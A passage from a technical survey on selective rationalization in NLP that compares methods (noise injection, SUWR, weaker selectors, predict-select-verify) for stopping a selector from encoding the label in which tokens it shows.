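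On the MultiRC reading test, Holvoet reports one run with the loss at each length. With 20% of the tokens selected, the degree of unfaithfulness was 0.04, compared with 0.11, 0.02 and 0.01 in the three ordinary runs. With 40% selected, it was 0.02, compared with 0.03 and 0.00 in the two ordinary runs. These few runs show no clear benefit from the loss.

The degree of unfaithfulness is a weaker test when training has already minimized a similar quantity. The penalty and the test both compare the partner with a model trained on full texts, and Holvoet appears to have used the same BERT network for both. A low score then partly confirms that the optimization worked. The selector could have found fragments that happen to push this network towards the right label, or the partner could have learned to reproduce the network's odd outputs on fragments.

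The share of the claim that is selected is better evidence, because the penalty doesn't include it and nobody can check a claim without reading it. The lowest share rose from 2% to 59%, and the overlap with human annotations rose too. To keep the accuracy comparison useful, a developer could reserve another independent predictor for testing, preferably one with a different architecture that has trained on random masks. This is not a complete safeguard, because Hsia and colleagues fooled an evaluator by practising on others trained in the same way.

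### Replace some of the selected words

Another approach damages the message before it reaches the predictor. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, replace some of the selected words with random ones during training, mostly the words that seem unimportant. Their measure of importance is TF-IDF, which is high for a word that is frequent in one text but rare in the others. If w_i is the score of word i and w_max is the highest score in the text, the probability of replacing the word is

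$$p_i=p\,|d|\;\frac{w_{\max}-w_i}{\sum_j (w_{\max}-w_j)}$$

Here |d| is the number of words in the text, and p sets the average replacement rate. The procedure has three steps:

1. The selector chooses its rationale as usual.
2. For each selected word, the program decides at random, with probability p_i, whether to replace it. The replacement comes from the whole vocabulary, but words that are typical of particular texts are less likely to be drawn.
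3. The predictor labels the altered rationale, and both networks learn from the result.

Suppose that in the film review "superb" and "drags" score 1, "acting" 0.8, "plot" 0.6, "but" 0.2, "The", "the" and "is" 0.1 each, and the full stop 0. With p at 0.2, the program replaces a selected full stop 35% of the time, "the" 32%, "plot" 14% and "acting" 7%, and it never replaces "superb".

The noise added during training makes a code unreliable if, for example, it uses a full stop to mean "positive" and "the" to mean "negative". Even if the selector never makes a mistake, a predictor that has to guess whenever noise replaces the signal gets only about 83% of the training labels right. Training therefore favours evidence that supports a higher accuracy. But if the model still uses the code after training, the code works perfectly, because the program no longer adds noise.

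The noise has little effect on other codes. In a position or count code, a random word in the same place carries the same signal as the original. A vocabulary split based on "plot" loses only 14% of its signals, and a dominant selector that shows "superb" loses none.

Storek and colleagues tested the method on a model with a BERT selector that selects 20% of the text. The F1 scores in the table measure the overlap between the selections and human annotations, and all figures are averages over five random seeds. The last two rows show results for models trained on IMDB reviews and tested on the annotated film reviews from the ERASER benchmark.

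| Data | Accuracy | With noise | F1 | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER film reviews | 84.0% | 85.7% | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.1% | 66.4% | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| FEVER | 82.1% | 78.2% | 36.7 | 39.5 |
| IMDB to ERASER, BERT weights trained | 82.4% | 87.9% | 27.6 | 33.3 |
| IMDB to ERASER, BERT weights fixed | 85.0% | 85.8% | 30.0 | 30.5 |

Agreement with annotators improved in every row, but this is only indirect evidence that the change removed codes. Storek and colleagues did not test whether the models used codes before or after the change. Noise might improve the selections simply by teaching the selector to avoid filler.

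On FEVER, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The ordinary model may have relied on a code there, or the noise may have removed words that matter. "Not" is common and so has a low TF-IDF score, but replacing it can reverse the correct label for a claim. Selections on FEVER were best with a replacement rate of 5%, compared with 30% on MultiRC. Storek and colleagues also found that the trained models sometimes skip ordinary words, such as "film", that belong in a good rationale.

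### Reveal one token at a time

A selector that reads the whole text can always classify it before choosing any words. Oosterhuis and colleagues remove this ability with a method called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. The selector starts with every token hidden and reads only the tokens it has already revealed. For the film review, this could happen as follows:

1. The selector picks a position without having read anything, so its probabilities are the same for every text. Suppose it picks the eighth.
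2. The program reveals "superb". From this word, the selector computes a probability of stopping, say 0.6. The program draws a random number and continues.
3. From "superb" alone, the selector picks another position, say the sixth, and the program reveals "acting".
4. The probability of stopping is now 0.95, and the program stops. The predictor labels the review from "acting" and "superb".

Once the program reveals a token, it never hides it again, even if the token turns out to be useless. A limit on the number of steps keeps the rationale short.

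To see why this prevents leakage, let c be the probability of stopping and a the probability of picking a given position next. The probability of revealing positions i₁ to i_k in that order and then stopping is

$$c(x_{i_1},\dots,x_{i_k})\prod_{t=0}^{k-1}\big[1-c(x_{i_1},\dots,x_{i_t})\big]\;a(i_{t+1}\mid x_{i_1},\dots,x_{i_t})$$

At t = 0, the list of revealed tokens is empty. The probability of the final mask is a sum of products, one for each order in which the selector could have revealed the same tokens. Every factor in these products depends only on tokens that end up in the rationale, so editing a hidden word cannot change the mask's probability, and the ENCODE-METER of Puli and colleagues would be zero. Joint training cannot undo this guarantee because it comes from how the model runs, not how it trains.

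A mask from SUWR can still predict the label. For example, the selector might always reveal the first token after revealing "superb", and the last token after revealing "drags". A mask-only classifier would learn this pattern, and the predictor might use it too. But the pattern only repeats information from a word that the reader can also see.

The main drawback of SUWR is that the selector must make its first pick blind, before it has seen any tokens. If it may reveal only one token and every combination of tokens is possible, the entire selection has to be blind. A blind pick works reasonably well for a medical record, where a given field always holds the same kind of information. In a review, the eighth token could be anything, so the selector may waste several picks before it finds a useful word. SUWR also needs more computation, because revealing 20 tokens one by one takes 20 runs of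 the selector instead of one.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on generated data and images, but not on text. One of their datasets has the same design as one used by Jethani and colleagues, with eleven features, the last of which determines which of the others matter. The oracle in the table always selects exactly the features that determine the label.

| Method | Deciding feature selected | Relevant features selected | Irrelevant share of the selection | AUROC |
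|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.818 |

SUWR learned to reveal the deciding feature first and nearly matched the oracle, so leaving the code out did not reduce accuracy on new data here. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives a model more ways to overfit. Overfitting would explain why the methods that beat the theoretical limit on the ten-feature problem did worse in this experiment, the only one to use separate test data.

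REAL-X had an irrelevant share of 41.9% in this experiment but 10.7% when Jethani and colleagues used the same design. The two groups may have tuned its penalty differently, so neither figure is a fixed property of the method.

On images of digits and clothing, SUWR was more accurate than both REAL-X and a method that selects the same positions in every image, given the same number of selected pixels or patches. On clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches than the fixed-position method was with ten, but on digits its advantage almost disappeared above 30 pixels.

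### Weaker selectors and fixed spans

A simpler measure is to use a selector that cannot classify well. A code that does not depend on the words can only transmit the label the selector predicts. If the selector classifies 70% of reviews correctly, a predictor that relies on the code can reach 70% accuracy at best, and a capable predictor may do better by using real evidence. Holvoet proposes replacing the BERT selector with an LSTM, an older and simpler kind of network, but did not test this.

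Fixing the selector's BERT weights makes it less able to learn the task. In the last two rows of the table from Storek and colleagues, the model with fixed weights was more accurate and agreed better with annotators than the one with trained weights when there was no noise. With noise, the model with trained weights did better on both measures. A weak selector seems to help when nothing else discourages codes, but it also finds worse evidence.

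For film reviews, it may be impossible to make the selector weak enough. In Treviso and Martins's experiments, a linear classifier that ignores word order labelled 89% of IMDB reviews correctly. A selector too weak to match this accuracy will probably also struggle to recognize which words express an opinion.

Requiring every rationale to be one span of fixed length removes the count code but not the position code, because the selector can still encode the label in where the span starts. The selector can also choose a span of praise or a span of criticism to match the label it has predicted. Single spans are easier to read, so meaningless rationales are easier to notice, but the selector can still decide the label.

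### Classify the full text first

Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order of the two steps. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same label, and the program verifies that they do. If f is the predictor, the condition is

$$f(m(x)\odot x)=f(x)$$

The selector cannot influence the label, so training doesn't reward it for encoding the label in its selection. The explanation also doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas select-then-predict models made between 12.6% and 22.2% more errors on IMDB than comparable networks that read the full reviews.

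Many selections can meet this condition, and some are useless. If the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.51 from the word "The" alone, that word passes verification for every positive review that begins with it. Requiring a higher probability would exclude this case. Jacovi and Goldberg instead look for selections that explain why the predictor chose one label and not another.

In one example, the predictor labels a news story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology, although the correct topic is business. The procedure starts with the longest selection that leads the predictor to answer "business", which is the article without its headline. It then searches for the smallest addition that restores the original answer. Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" is enough. The developer learns which words can switch the prediction to the wrong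 topic.

The search can take a lot of computation. Jacovi and Goldberg propose trying the additions by brute force, and a review of 200 tokens has 1,313,400 possible selections of exactly three tokens. They give only individual examples, so it is unclear how often people would find the results useful.

Zheng and colleagues object that the procedure runs the predictor on sentences with missing words, which differ from its training data and could produce arbitrary answers. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training, but the problem remains if those masks are much longer or shorter than the selections. Even with suitable training, the predictor's output on a fragment only shows how it uses those words in isolation, which may differ from how it used them in the full text.

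Zheng and colleagues therefore prefer to keep selection before prediction. They think the selector should gather all the relevant evidence without favouring a label, and the predictor should weigh it. But checking that a selector does this requires understanding how it works, so their original objection to black-box selectors still applies.

In predict-select-verify, the rationale shows only that the selected words are enough to make the predictor return the same label. This is true by construction, but it doesn't establish that those words caused the original decision. The method also loses the guarantee that words outside the rationale had no influence, because the predictor processes the full text. In the film review, "drags" may have lowered the predictor's confidence even if the rationale contains only "acting" and "superb".

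### Which methods stop a dominant selector?

In the example with "Iran" and "disappointed", joint training raised the predictor's probability of "negative" for the word "disappointed" from 0.6 to 0.9.

REAL-X removes this increase. Its predictor receives "disappointed" from all kinds of reviews and outputs 0.6, so the selector would score better by showing "Iran", the stronger signal in the example. If training also rewards selections that resemble human rationales, the selector may still leave out "Iran". Holvoet's loss works similarly, since it penalizes the gap between 0.9 and the fixed model's output. Neither method stops a selector from choosing one label for a mixed review and showing only the words that support it.

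SUWR prevents a word from influencing the selection without appearing in the rationale. The program can use "Iran" to choose later words only after revealing it, and the word then stays in the rationale. The reader can therefore see that the model had access to the country's name when it classified the review.

In predict-select-verify, the selector no longer decides the label, so Jacovi and Goldberg consider a dominant selector impossible. The rationale may still mislead the reader about the reason for the prediction. The predictor could return "negative" because of "Iran", and the selector could then find that "disappointed" alone produces the same label. This rationale would pass verification, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" could still change the prediction.

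SUWR therefore has the strongest guarantee, but its experiments did not include text. The methods that were tested on text have weaker guarantees, and their results are hard to compare. Holvoet (2025) and Storek et al. (2023) both used FEVER and BERT, but Holvoet's models selected individual tokens, while those of Storek et al. selected whole sentences. Holvoet measured how well another predictor could use the rationales, while Storek et al. measured agreement with annotators. Running EVAL-X and a mask-only classifier on both sets of models would show which method leaves less of the label in the choice of tokens.
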